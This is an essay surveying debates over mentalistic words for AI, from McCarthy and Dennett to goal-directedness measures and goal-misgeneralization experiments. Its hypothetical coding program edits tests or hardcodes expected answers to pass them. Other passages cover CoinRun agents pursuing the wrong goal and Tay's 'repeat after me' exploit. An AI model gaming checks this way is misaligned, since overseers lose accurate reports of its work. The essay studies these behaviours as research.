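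In reinforcement learning, "curiosity" often means an extra reward for reaching situations that the program predicts badly. This bonus might equal the program's error in predicting the next image, so it shrinks as the predictions improve. This encourages exploration. But a television showing random static would keep producing the bonus, because nothing can learn to predict the next picture. Someone who reasons from the word "curiosity" will expect the program to get bored and leave, as a curious person soon would, even though the formula rewards it for staying.

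Lipton and Steinhardt do not want to remove all such language, since it can acknowledge a useful source of inspiration. But they point out that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later authors must either repeat it, along with its associations, or replace it and confuse readers who know the old term.

Melanie Mitchell (not the Mitchell who defined learning) revived McDermott's phrase for modern machine learning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argues that a machine that had learned something in the human sense should be able to use it in other contexts. Machines often could not, and researchers had set up a subfield, transfer learning, to work on the problem. She also quotes two members of the AlphaGo team. Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo's "goal" was to beat the best human players, and David Silver said that near the end of a game it "thought it would win".

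Silver's remark is easy to paraphrase, since AlphaGo calculates an estimate of its chance of winning and the estimate had become high. "Goal" is harder to paraphrase because Hassabis might have meant the objective the team used in training, the team's own ambition, or a property of the finished program. Melanie Mitchell anticipates the defence that such language is shorthand, and answers that it can mislead the public and "unconsciously shape" how experts think about their systems. The quotations show how experts talk, but she doesn't compare the conclusions they reach with and without this language, which would be needed to show that it shapes their thinking. Ibrahim and Cheng have since looked for its influence in the assumptions behind language model research.

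Her strongest examples are the names of benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models. When programs scored higher than people on tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, news outlets ran headlines saying that machines were better at understanding language. The tests covered only limited versions of the abilities in their names, and some allowed shortcuts. For example, if most of the contradicting sentence pairs in a test contain the word "not", a model can score well at identifying contradictions by looking for "not". Under McDermott's remedy, a benchmark would have a neutral name such as Test 12, which would lead readers to ask what was in the test when they heard that a program had beaten people on it.

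A paper's title can assume more than its text does. Language models often answer better when asked to write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call a chain of thought. LaCroix and colleagues note that the best-known paper on the method leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". Its title, however, says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

The main reply to all these examples is that a premature label doesn't show that the ability is missing. McDermott considered the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", and asked him to show that G0034 carries out some part of understanding, which it might. Replacing a procedure's names with numbers removes a bad reason for believing that it understands English, but a procedure that really did understand English would look just as empty afterwards.

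Melanie Mitchell was writing in mid-2021, and language models have since become much better at tasks they weren't separately trained for. "Learning" in her demanding sense may overstate what an early image classifier did but come closer to describing a later system. Researchers used the same word for both, so their use of it is not evidence of whether a system learns in her sense.

Critics can also assume a conclusion. LaCroix and colleagues write in their list that when a model "introspects", it does not access its own internal states and only produces text resembling a description of them. They also report an experimental definition that leaves the question open, under which a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact that a stronger model can't recover, even with access to the first model's training data. Perhaps no model passes a well-designed test of this kind, but researchers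 would have to establish that by experiment, not in a glossary entry.

### Selling the system

Some critics charge that people choose these words for their promotional value. Most common words have several related meanings, which is called polysemy. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when speakers exploit it for rhetorical, financial or ideological gain. They coin "glosslighting" for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one.

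They give the example of "agent", quoting Google's description of AI agents as systems that "pursue goals" and have some autonomy to make decisions. When challenged, a company can fall back on a much smaller claim. An "agentic" system, on their account, is a loop in which a program generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The word therefore attracts investors by suggesting initiative, and engineers still accept it because it also describes the loop.

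The practice need not involve dishonesty. LaCroix and colleagues call it strategic because its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it. A striking term helps a paper get noticed, a product stand out and a journalist write a headline. They trace the incentive to the name "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy chose in 1955 partly to attract attention and funding. They argue that scare quotes or a footnote do not excuse researchers, who can foresee that the public will take the words literally.

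Such wording can also protect a company after something goes wrong. Brookings, the Washington research institute, observes that responsibility seems less clear when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is an example. Within 16 hours it had posted nearly 100,000 messages, many of them racist or misogynistic. Saying that Tay "learned" racism makes it sound like a child influenced by bad company. Brooker and colleagues prefer to say that its designers had not made it filter out instructions to reproduce such content.

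They add that the users who corrupted Tay were not fooled by its human manner. These users worked out that it stored and reused phrases, found that it would copy anything after the words "repeat after me", and coordinated what they fed it. The designers misjudged the situation by expecting users to talk to Tay politely.

A defender can reply that a speaker's motive does not settle whether a claim is true, so a company that profits from saying its system pursues goals might still be right. LaCroix and colleagues' own term, "glosslighting", also comes close to doing what it was coined to criticise. It is built on "gaslighting", which to most readers means deliberately manipulating someone into doubting their sanity. A footnote explains that philosophers and psychologists generally agree that gaslighting need not be intentional. The term therefore evokes an accusation of deliberate manipulation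 while leaving its users a milder definition to fall back on.

The charge also concerns listeners more than speakers. LaCroix and colleagues quote the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who holds that problematic terms do no harm when specialists use them among themselves, because there they work as technical vocabulary. The harm comes when people who don't know the definitions hear them. An investor who hears "agent" may imagine an employee and be badly misled, even if the engineer who said it never confused the two.

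## The view that the words are justified when they predict

An engineer who says that her program "wants" something can defend the word without calling it shorthand. She can say that it helps her predict what the program will do, much as saying what people want helps us predict what they will do. Philosophers call this kind of defence instrumental because it rests on the description being useful. On this view, a name is good if it leads the programmer to expect the right things, and a wishful mnemonic such as UNDERSTAND is bad because it misleads her.

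John McCarthy and Daniel Dennett developed the view using thermostats and chess programs as examples. Dennett later made the stronger claim that a description which predicts well enough describes something real.

### McCarthy's conditions

McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that saying a machine believes or wants something is legitimate when the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The statement is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought such statements were perhaps never logically required, even about people.

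McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room is one degree too cold and off when it is one degree too hot. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. He admitted that the beliefs are of little use here, since anyone can understand a thermostat without them. But the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

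The heating system in his own house was harder to understand. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Talk of beliefs gave him two sensible places to look, but the fault was elsewhere. A plumber found that a controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

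McCarthy argued that this sort of talk is useful even to people who have a program's complete code, because they usually can't observe its state at a given moment, simulating it might be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations would give them a general statement about its behaviour. Suppose a shared computer refuses to run one user's job. It may "believe" that he has used up his quota, or that he has just had a turn, and he can check both possibilities while knowing little about the code.

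His argument also applies to large neural networks. A programmer who suspects that a computer has a false belief about a quota can then find where the computer stores the quota. But nobody wrote such a record into a neural network, so a researcher may have to rely on the prediction alone.

McCarthy also set standards for choosing which beliefs and goals to ascribe to a machine. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and change sensibly as new information comes in. As much of the behaviour as possible should follow from the rule that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets of beliefs and goals explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller is better. This rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone, which has no behaviour for them to explain.

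### "Is trying"

In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy explained these ideas to general readers. He called it silly to say "This terminal hates me!" and hit the terminal, but he defended anthropomorphism when it conveys something people can't say as conveniently otherwise.

McCarthy thought a sentence like "The dog wants to go out" was useful because it resembles what people say about each other, and because it is connected with the dog's behaviour, with predictions about the dog and with its nervous system. He also denied that the sentence is shorthand for any one of those three. An owner can tell that the dog wants to go out from several kinds of behaviour, such as whining or scratching at the door, and knows very little about its nervous system.

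He made an even stronger claim about "trying". A machine may have several ways of achieving a goal, including some that nobody has thought of. If it does something nobody foresaw, but which people can later explain by the goal, he wrote, "we have no choice but to use 'is trying' or some synonym".

Suppose a program has to repair a piece of software until it passes ten tests. Its developers expect it to edit the software, but they find that it has edited the tests. A list of everything they had seen it do would not have included this. The description "it is trying to get the tests to pass" covers both the repairs and the edits to the tests. The developers could also say that it "selects actions that increase the number of passes", but McCarthy could fairly reply that this means the same thing.

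The weak point in his claim is the word "later". People can find a goal to explain almost anything after it has happened. If the program had deleted the software, someone could have said it was trying to save disk space. The developers should give such an explanation little credit until it has predicted something they didn't already know.

### One chess move, predicted three ways

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, or stances, for predicting a chess computer's next move. Suppose the computer has 30 legal moves, and its opponent has just left her queen where the computer's knight can take it without losing anything in return.

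To predict the computer's reply from the physical stance, she would need to know its exact physical state and the relevant laws of nature, then trace the electrical effects of her move through every circuit. Dennett thought this would be possible in principle but pointless. However, the physical stance is the only one from which she can predict a breakdown, such as the computer failing to reply because it is unplugged.

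From the design stance, she would need to know the program and assume that the machine runs it properly, but she wouldn't need to know what the circuits are made of. Perhaps the program gives a queen nine points and a knight three, looks a few moves ahead and picks the move with the best total. She works through the instructions and finds that taking the queen gives the best total. If the programmer had typed 0 instead of 9 for the queen's value, she would discover that too and predict a different move.

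From the intentional stance, she can ignore the circuits and the program. She needs to know the rules of chess, the computer's goal of winning and what information it has about the board. She also has to play well enough to work out the best move. She predicts that the computer will take the queen because that is the rational move. This assumes that the program is working and also well designed, so the typing error would make her predict the wrong move.

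Most positions have no such obvious move. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) said that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position have some merit. He later estimated that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three in this example.

In 1971 Dennett treated the choice of stance as practical. Someone playing against a computer can use the intentional stance, someone redesigning its program the design stance, and someone repairing it the physical stance. He thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really had beliefs, because he claimed only that ascribing them helped people predict what it would do. By 1981 he held that anything whose behaviour people can reliably and extensively predict with the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". In his view, people can choose whether to adopt the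 stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used data compression to explain what this fact consists of. In his example, a picture has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, and each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Stating the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots are misprinted, the sender can state the rule and list the exceptions, using about 10 bits to locate each one, and still save hundreds of bits.

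Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has found that description. If every dot has an even chance of being the wrong colour, listing the exceptions takes up all the space the shorter description saved, and no pattern remains.

The same calculation works for chess. Specifying one of 30 legal moves takes 4.9 bits. Suppose the intentional stance gives a shortlist of three equally likely moves, and the computer's move is on it nine times out of ten. Describing a move then takes 2.4 bits on average, including the moves that aren't on the shortlist. Over 40 moves, the total falls from 196 bits to 95. Describing the goal also takes some bits, but not many for anyone who already knows what winning at chess means.

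Dennett's most extreme example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. One rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. In principle, a huge pattern of cells can work as a computer and play chess. Someone who knows the rule can predict every cell perfectly, but may have to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps to find the next chess move. Someone who realises that the pattern is playing chess can guess the move in her head, though she may be wrong. She has found a real regularity in the grid, even though one can state the grid's complete physics without referring to chess.

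This goes beyond convenience, because the regularity would be there even if nobody had noticed or used it. But it is a weaker claim than that of Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, who held that beliefs are real only if a matching pattern of structures exists in the brain. Dennett thought some version of Fodor's idea would probably turn out to be true, but that it was a separate hypothesis. By Dennett's standard, researchers could establish that a model has a goal without finding anything inside it that represents the goal.

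He also allowed that the same data can contain several real patterns. He imagined two people betting on what comes next in a series. One uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, and the other uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. If both make money, the patterns their rules describe are both real. In the same way, "it wants to please the user" and "it repeats the user's opinions" might both predict a chatbot's answers well enough to describe real patterns in them.

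Some philosophers think this is too permissive. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objected that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purpose, and that Dennett avoided saying exactly how beliefs and desires relate to physical processes. Martínez and a colleague at the University of Barcelona have since developed a more formal criterion using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce some data when given other information. This makes the test of whether a pattern is real more exact, but some real patterns, such as the black bars made of dots, don't involve goals.

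### Thermostats and stones

The philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's claim about thermostats his favourite exaggeration about computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). He recalled asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy listing the three beliefs. Searle told the story as a joke at McCarthy's expense, but it raises a serious objection. If a thermostat has beliefs because talk of beliefs fits its behaviour, a falling stone might as well want to reach the ground.

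Physics predicts that a stone dropped from 20 metres will land after about two seconds, at about 20 metres per second. Saying that the stone wants to go down also predicts that it will fall, but it adds nothing to the physics, and it falsely suggests that a stone on a ledge will look for a way off.

Dennett himself raised the objection that this view would let us attribute beliefs and desires to anything, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. He replied that everyone already knew it would, and that he had chosen the belief and the desire to fit. The intentional stance is justified only when it predicts more than a rival description does, or predicts as much with less work.

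A thermostat barely meets this standard, and an engineer who understands it doesn't need the stance. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a minimal case, but held that it believes at most that something is too high or too low. The same device could control the water level in a tank, so it has no concept of heat or rooms.

The reply seems to make having beliefs depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles, and so would not need the intentional stance for us, just as an engineer doesn't need it for a thermostat. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers. But Dennett argued that they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

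### What a practitioner would have to compare

The developers whose program edited its tests could test whether the word "trying" is justified. They would need to write down a rival description, choose a situation new to the program, and record predictions from both descriptions before seeing what the program does.

Suppose the rival explanation is that the program edits the test file whenever a repair is difficult. The developers lock the file. If the program is trying to get the tests to pass, it may look for another shortcut, such as making the software recognise the ten test inputs and return the expected answers. The developers predict that this will happen in 80% of attempts if the program has that goal, and in 10% if the rival explanation is correct. They then run 100 attempts, and it happens in 70.

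The developers can score each description by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, as in training a language model, but in base 2 so that the score is in bits. Lower is better, and the goal description scores 92 bits while the rival scores 237. If the shortcut had appeared in only 5 attempts, the goal description would have scored 222 bits and the rival 31, and the developers should have preferred the rival. Researchers have proposed measures of goal-directedness based on predictive gains of this kind.

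The developers need to compare the goal with more than one rival explanation, because the first one they chose may be poor. Perhaps the training data included a lot of software that stored its answers, and the program copies this habit when it gets stuck. That habit would also predict the 70 shortcuts. To tell whether the program has the habit or the goal, the developers could change the test inputs on every run, so that stored answers no longer pass. A program with the habit would keep storing answers, while one that is trying to pass would tend to do something else.

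The two descriptions might also predict equally well, but only after the developers have written 40 rules, one for each kind of obstacle. A single sentence about a goal would then be simpler, and would be justified on Dennett's view. People wouldn't make this comparison for a remark to a colleague, but anyone who publishes the claim that a program has a goal, and relies on prediction to justify it, needs to.

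### A chatbot with one desire

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) applied Dennett's approach to chatbots. He distinguished deep theories, which treat beliefs and desires as internal states that cause behaviour, from shallow theories, which treat them as dispositions to behave in certain ways. He chose a shallow theory partly to give chatbots the benefit of the doubt.

The physical stance is hopeless for predicting a system with billions of parameters. The design stance lets people predict that a chatbot will give a suitable reply, but not which one. To show what the intentional stance adds, Frankish asked ChatGPT whether and where the novelist Honoré de Balzac had married. It said he had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and it said no. Someone who treats the chatbot as believing its first answer can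 predict the second.

He nevertheless concluded that chatbots have only a limited range of mental states and perform just one type of intentional action. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman summarises his reasoning in the blog post *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers, we will find …* (2026). Training has made chatbots play a game of human-like conversation. Ascribing to a chatbot the single desire to play this game gives people all the predictive power of the intentional stance, so they have no reason to add a desire to inform, help or confide. Human speech is different because people's other behaviour supports what they say, as when someone who says she wants to leave also picks up her coat.

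This follows Dennett's rule against ascribing more than prediction requires. It also explains why a chatbot can ask for something in one conversation and deny wanting it in the next, since either reply may be a good move in the game. But the game often allows several good moves. For example, a chatbot can plausibly agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and the desire to play does not predict which it will do. If "it wants to please the user" kept predicting the choice better than rival explanations, Frankish's own standard would seem to justify ascribing that desire too. His contrast with human speech is also less sharp for systems that do more than talk, such as those that edit files and run other programs.

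### Slipping from "as if" to projection

Hullman accepts much of the instrumental defence. She sees no principled line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that people find it convenient to treat as if they did. But she worries that people who begin by reasoning as if a system had a belief then start projecting human qualities onto it, and are bad at noticing the change.

She thinks McCarthy's defence works best for debugging, where nobody is likely to mistake the program for a human. Assuming that a cash machine "knows" an account is empty helps a customer work out how to get cash. A suicidal person, however, may be talking to a chatbot that writes as though it fully understood his situation. Assuming that it understands may make its next reply easy to predict, but relying on that understanding could still harm him.

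McCarthy similarly warned that we "can easily fool ourselves when there is something we want to believe". Hullman's evidence for the slip is mostly experience, such as how readily new programmers assume that a program is smarter than it is. She doesn't measure how often researchers make the slip. It can happen even when the original prediction was right, because a word that has predicted well in one setting gives people confidence to use it in others, where nobody has compared it with a rival.

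### What a researcher could write

Suppose a chatbot agrees with false statements more often when users endorse them, but not when those users enjoy being corrected. McCarthy would let a researcher write that the chatbot "is trying to please the user" if this helped her predict or repair it, but he would want more evidence before she wrote that it "likes" the user, because he thought that liking someone requires a concept of that person's welfare.

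Dennett would let a researcher drop any "as if" once her description had predicted new cases better than its rivals. He would want her to ascribe to the model only what the predictions required. If "it seeks approval" predicted the same answers as "it wants the user to be happy", she should write the first.

On Frankish's account, she could write that the chatbot is playing a conversational game in which agreement is often a good move, but not that it agrees because it cares how the user feels.

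Hullman prefers wording that makes clear that a person is interpreting the model's output. She suggests "human story", "so-called reasoning" or "fake reasoning" for the text that a model produces when asked to show its reasoning. "So-called" leaves open whether the model reasons, but a researcher who writes "fake" is claiming that it doesn't, which also needs evidence.

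## The view that the words name a property that can be tested

A researcher who says that a model is "trying" to do something may mean that this is true of the model, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. On this view, a model is goal-directed to some degree, much as a bridge can bear a certain load. Measuring or describing this property badly does not change it. To defend the view, researchers need a definition of goal-directedness that mentions only the system and its surroundings, and a test that some systems fail.

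Two influential definitions are inspired by Dennett. One is based on what a system would do if its actions had different effects, and the other on how well a goal predicts what the system does.

### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it behaves if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

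Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

When the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse that always turns right is doing as well as it can, but so is a clockwork mouse that can only turn right. To tell them apart, an experimenter can put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give each mouse enough runs to discover the change. The clockwork mouse will keep turning right. If the real mouse switches to the left, its choice depended on where the cheese was likely to be.

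Kenton and colleagues also use experiments to separate what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. If the cheese were on the right and the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped the wrong way, a mouse seeking the cheese would choose left to end up on the right. To test whether it wants the right-hand square itself or only the cheese, the experimenter can give out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse no longer adjusts to changes in the ice, the square mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

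A thermostat fails the test. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, and the room will get colder. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

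They also conclude that most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training is over, because their parameters no longer change. If somebody swaps the left and right controls of a maze program, the program will keep sending the signal that used to mean left. Training it again with the swapped controls would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. By this definition, a researcher who points at the dot on her screen and says that it is trying to reach the exit should usually say this of the dot and its training together.

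A system with fixed parameters may still adapt when the consequences of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. An experimenter can do the same with a language model. If the model is told that the controls have been swapped, and then reliably gives the opposite command, it has adapted without any change to its parameters.

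The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but that answer can depend on how the tester draws the causal diagram. The method separates ordinary variables, such as which way the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as the probability that the cheese is on the right. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that nothing determines which variables are mechanisms. When they diagram the same mouse with and without mechanism variables, the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the diagrams.

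### A goal against a guess

MacDermott and colleagues' own measure gives a number instead. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and it works in three steps.

The tester first picks a possible goal and writes it as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. She then works out how a system with this goal would behave at each level of success, from the worst possible to perfect. Many policies reach any given level, and she takes the most random one, so that she assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. Finally, she finds the level at which the resulting policy best predicts what the system actually does, and compares that prediction with a uniform guess, which gives every available action the same probability. In symbols,

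MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( ln π*(D | Pa) − ln (1/n) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy, and π* stands for the noisy goal-pursuing policies she compares with it. D is a decision, Pa is the information available when the system makes it, and n is the number of actions it could take. The sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system does. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

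The simplest case has one decision and two actions. A mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, and goes towards it 90% of the time. The noisy policy that predicts this best also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.9. Its average log probability is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

A uniform guess gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 is −0.693. The score is the difference, −0.325 − (−0.693), or about 0.37 nats. A prediction of 99% would have been too confident and would have scored only 0.22 nats, because it would lose so much on the runs when the mouse went the wrong way.

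A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the example in the paper, scores 0.19, and one that picks a direction at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how much the behaviour depends on the goal, whether the mouse seeks it or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a tester who dislikes this can give such a mouse a negative score.

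The score can also be read as an amount of evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese on nine runs out of ten, that exact record is about 40 times more probable under the noisy cheese-seeking description than under random choice. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. A single run would give much weaker evidence. Scores add up over decisions, so a long task can produce a higher score than a short one.

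MEG is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect. A thermometer can't be goal-directed towards a warm room, however closely its reading follows the temperature, because nothing it does changes the temperature.

### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on the game for 200 million time steps, using 100,000 different levels. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so the program would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level.

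A researcher watching the trained program on these levels could have predicted its behaviour equally well by saying that it wanted the coin or that it wanted to go right. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. If the program wanted the coin, it should have stopped or turned back for it, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training.

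Counting coins alone would have been a misleading test of the program's interest in them, because a program that runs right will pick up many by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained program got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought the difference probably came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They also watched the trained program jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

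Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, a player that cannot see the coin, and found that their program missed the coin less often than this player would. The coin may therefore have influenced the program somewhat, and "it wants to go right" may be slightly too simple.

The program could also have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, so that a program heading for the wall would stay there and one heading right would pass through. The program reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going.

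Another part of the program, however, had learned something different. This part, called the critic, estimates future reward during training, and its estimates help to adjust the policy. The estimates were highest when the player was next to the wall, before passing through it. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The question of what the program wants therefore has no single answer, because "it wants to go right" fits the part that selected actions, while "it values reaching the wall" fits the critic.

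Programs were much more likely to go for the coin in the test when it had been in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected them wherever they were.

These experiments are the best support for treating claims about "trying" as testable. As with the moved exit in the maze, a description that had fitted everything the program did in training turned out to be wrong. Dennett could accept this too, since the description stopped predicting the program's behaviour once the coin moved. He may still disagree with someone who thinks "trying" names a property about whether that property is more than a pattern in the behaviour.

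Armstrong and colleagues also show how easily a description can go beyond what was tested. They write that in one level their standard program stays on the left, "too afraid to go near the monsters", and a footnote asks readers to pardon the anthropomorphism. They had good evidence about which way the program was heading, but none that it was afraid. Their paper promotes a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. A program using it, with one bit of human feedback about which of two goals was correct, got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

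### Language models with blocks to measure

A low MEG score may mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

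GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

The achievable result is what the model would get if it fully used its abilities, so a model with weak abilities can still score 1.

In one of the tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Suppose a separate test shows that it estimates heights well enough to pick towers averaging 17 cm, but the towers it builds average 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over the random average out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

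To find the achievable result, Everitt and colleagues asked each model to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or build the towers while random errors and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work.

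They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

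The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures something about the model and not just the task. This ranking also differed from a ranking by ability. For example, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But encouragement didn't bring a model close to what it could have achieved.

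All eight models are now old, and all the tasks used blocks. Everitt and colleagues would want hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before treating the score as reliable. They also tested only the goal given in the prompt. A company may have trained its model to give short answers and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring the blocks carefully. If so, a low score for building towers might reflect that competing goal rather than the lack of a goal.

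Their language is less precise than their formula. They ask how "motivated" models are, whether the models "slack off", and whether some become less "impatient" when a subtask comes last. The formula gives the same score whether a model stops measuring because of something like impatience or because training has made long answers less likely.

More recent work also looks inside the models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out a way to combine behavioural tests with probes, which are small programs trained to read particular information from a network's internal activity. The behavioural tests change the environment in controlled ways and set tasks with several goals. If a probe could read the exit's position from a maze program's activity, and altering that activity changed the program's moves, this would be evidence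 about what produced the behaviour. Reading the position alone would not be enough, because a network can contain information that has no effect on what it does.

### The tester's choices

Someone who thinks that goal-directedness is a property of the model has to explain why the score depends so much on which possible goals the tester considers. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that it does. If the tester counts a system's own actions as possible goals, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because it perfectly achieves the goal of doing what it does. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be uninformative. If the tester leaves out the outcome that the system is actually pursuing, the score may be far too low.

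A policy's score can be misleading even when it is measured against a reasonable goal. In one of their experiments, the best policy for reaching any of four goal squares in a small grid scored 18.9 on the goal its designers had set. When an algorithm searched for a utility function that predicted the policy better, the score rose to about 35. The policy always went to the nearest of the four squares, so a narrower goal described it better.

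A defender of this view can compare measuring a model's goal-directedness to measuring how well a key fits a lock. The result depends on the lock, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, a researcher has to specify a goal, a set of outcomes and a range of situations before she can measure how goal-directed a model is, but the score then doesn't depend on her attitude to the model.

A researcher can still overlook the test that would distinguish between two possible goals. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to go to a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Tests with only yellow lines could not have shown whether colour or shape mattered.

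A working thermostat scores 0.69 nats per decision towards a comfortable room, as much as the perfect mouse. A switch jammed on would score the same in a house that was always cold, since "on" would always be the best action. MEG measures behaviour only in the situations that occur, so the two scores would differ only if the house was sometimes warm.

Kenton and colleagues' test excludes both devices, unless the tester includes the devices' designers. Someone who prefers MEG can accept that a thermostat is slightly goal-directed, and say that it differs from a person in how many goals it can pursue and in how many situations. This position is consistent, but it makes "the model scored above zero" a very weak claim.

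Role-play is harder to deal with. A chatbot that plays a pushy car salesman at a user's request may offer credit when the user worries about price and cite crash tests when the user worries about safety. Its answers depend on what would lead to a sale, so within that conversation it could pass a test for having the goal of selling the car. When the user ends the game, the goal disappears. Frankish would say that the chatbot only ever had the desire to play its conversational game.

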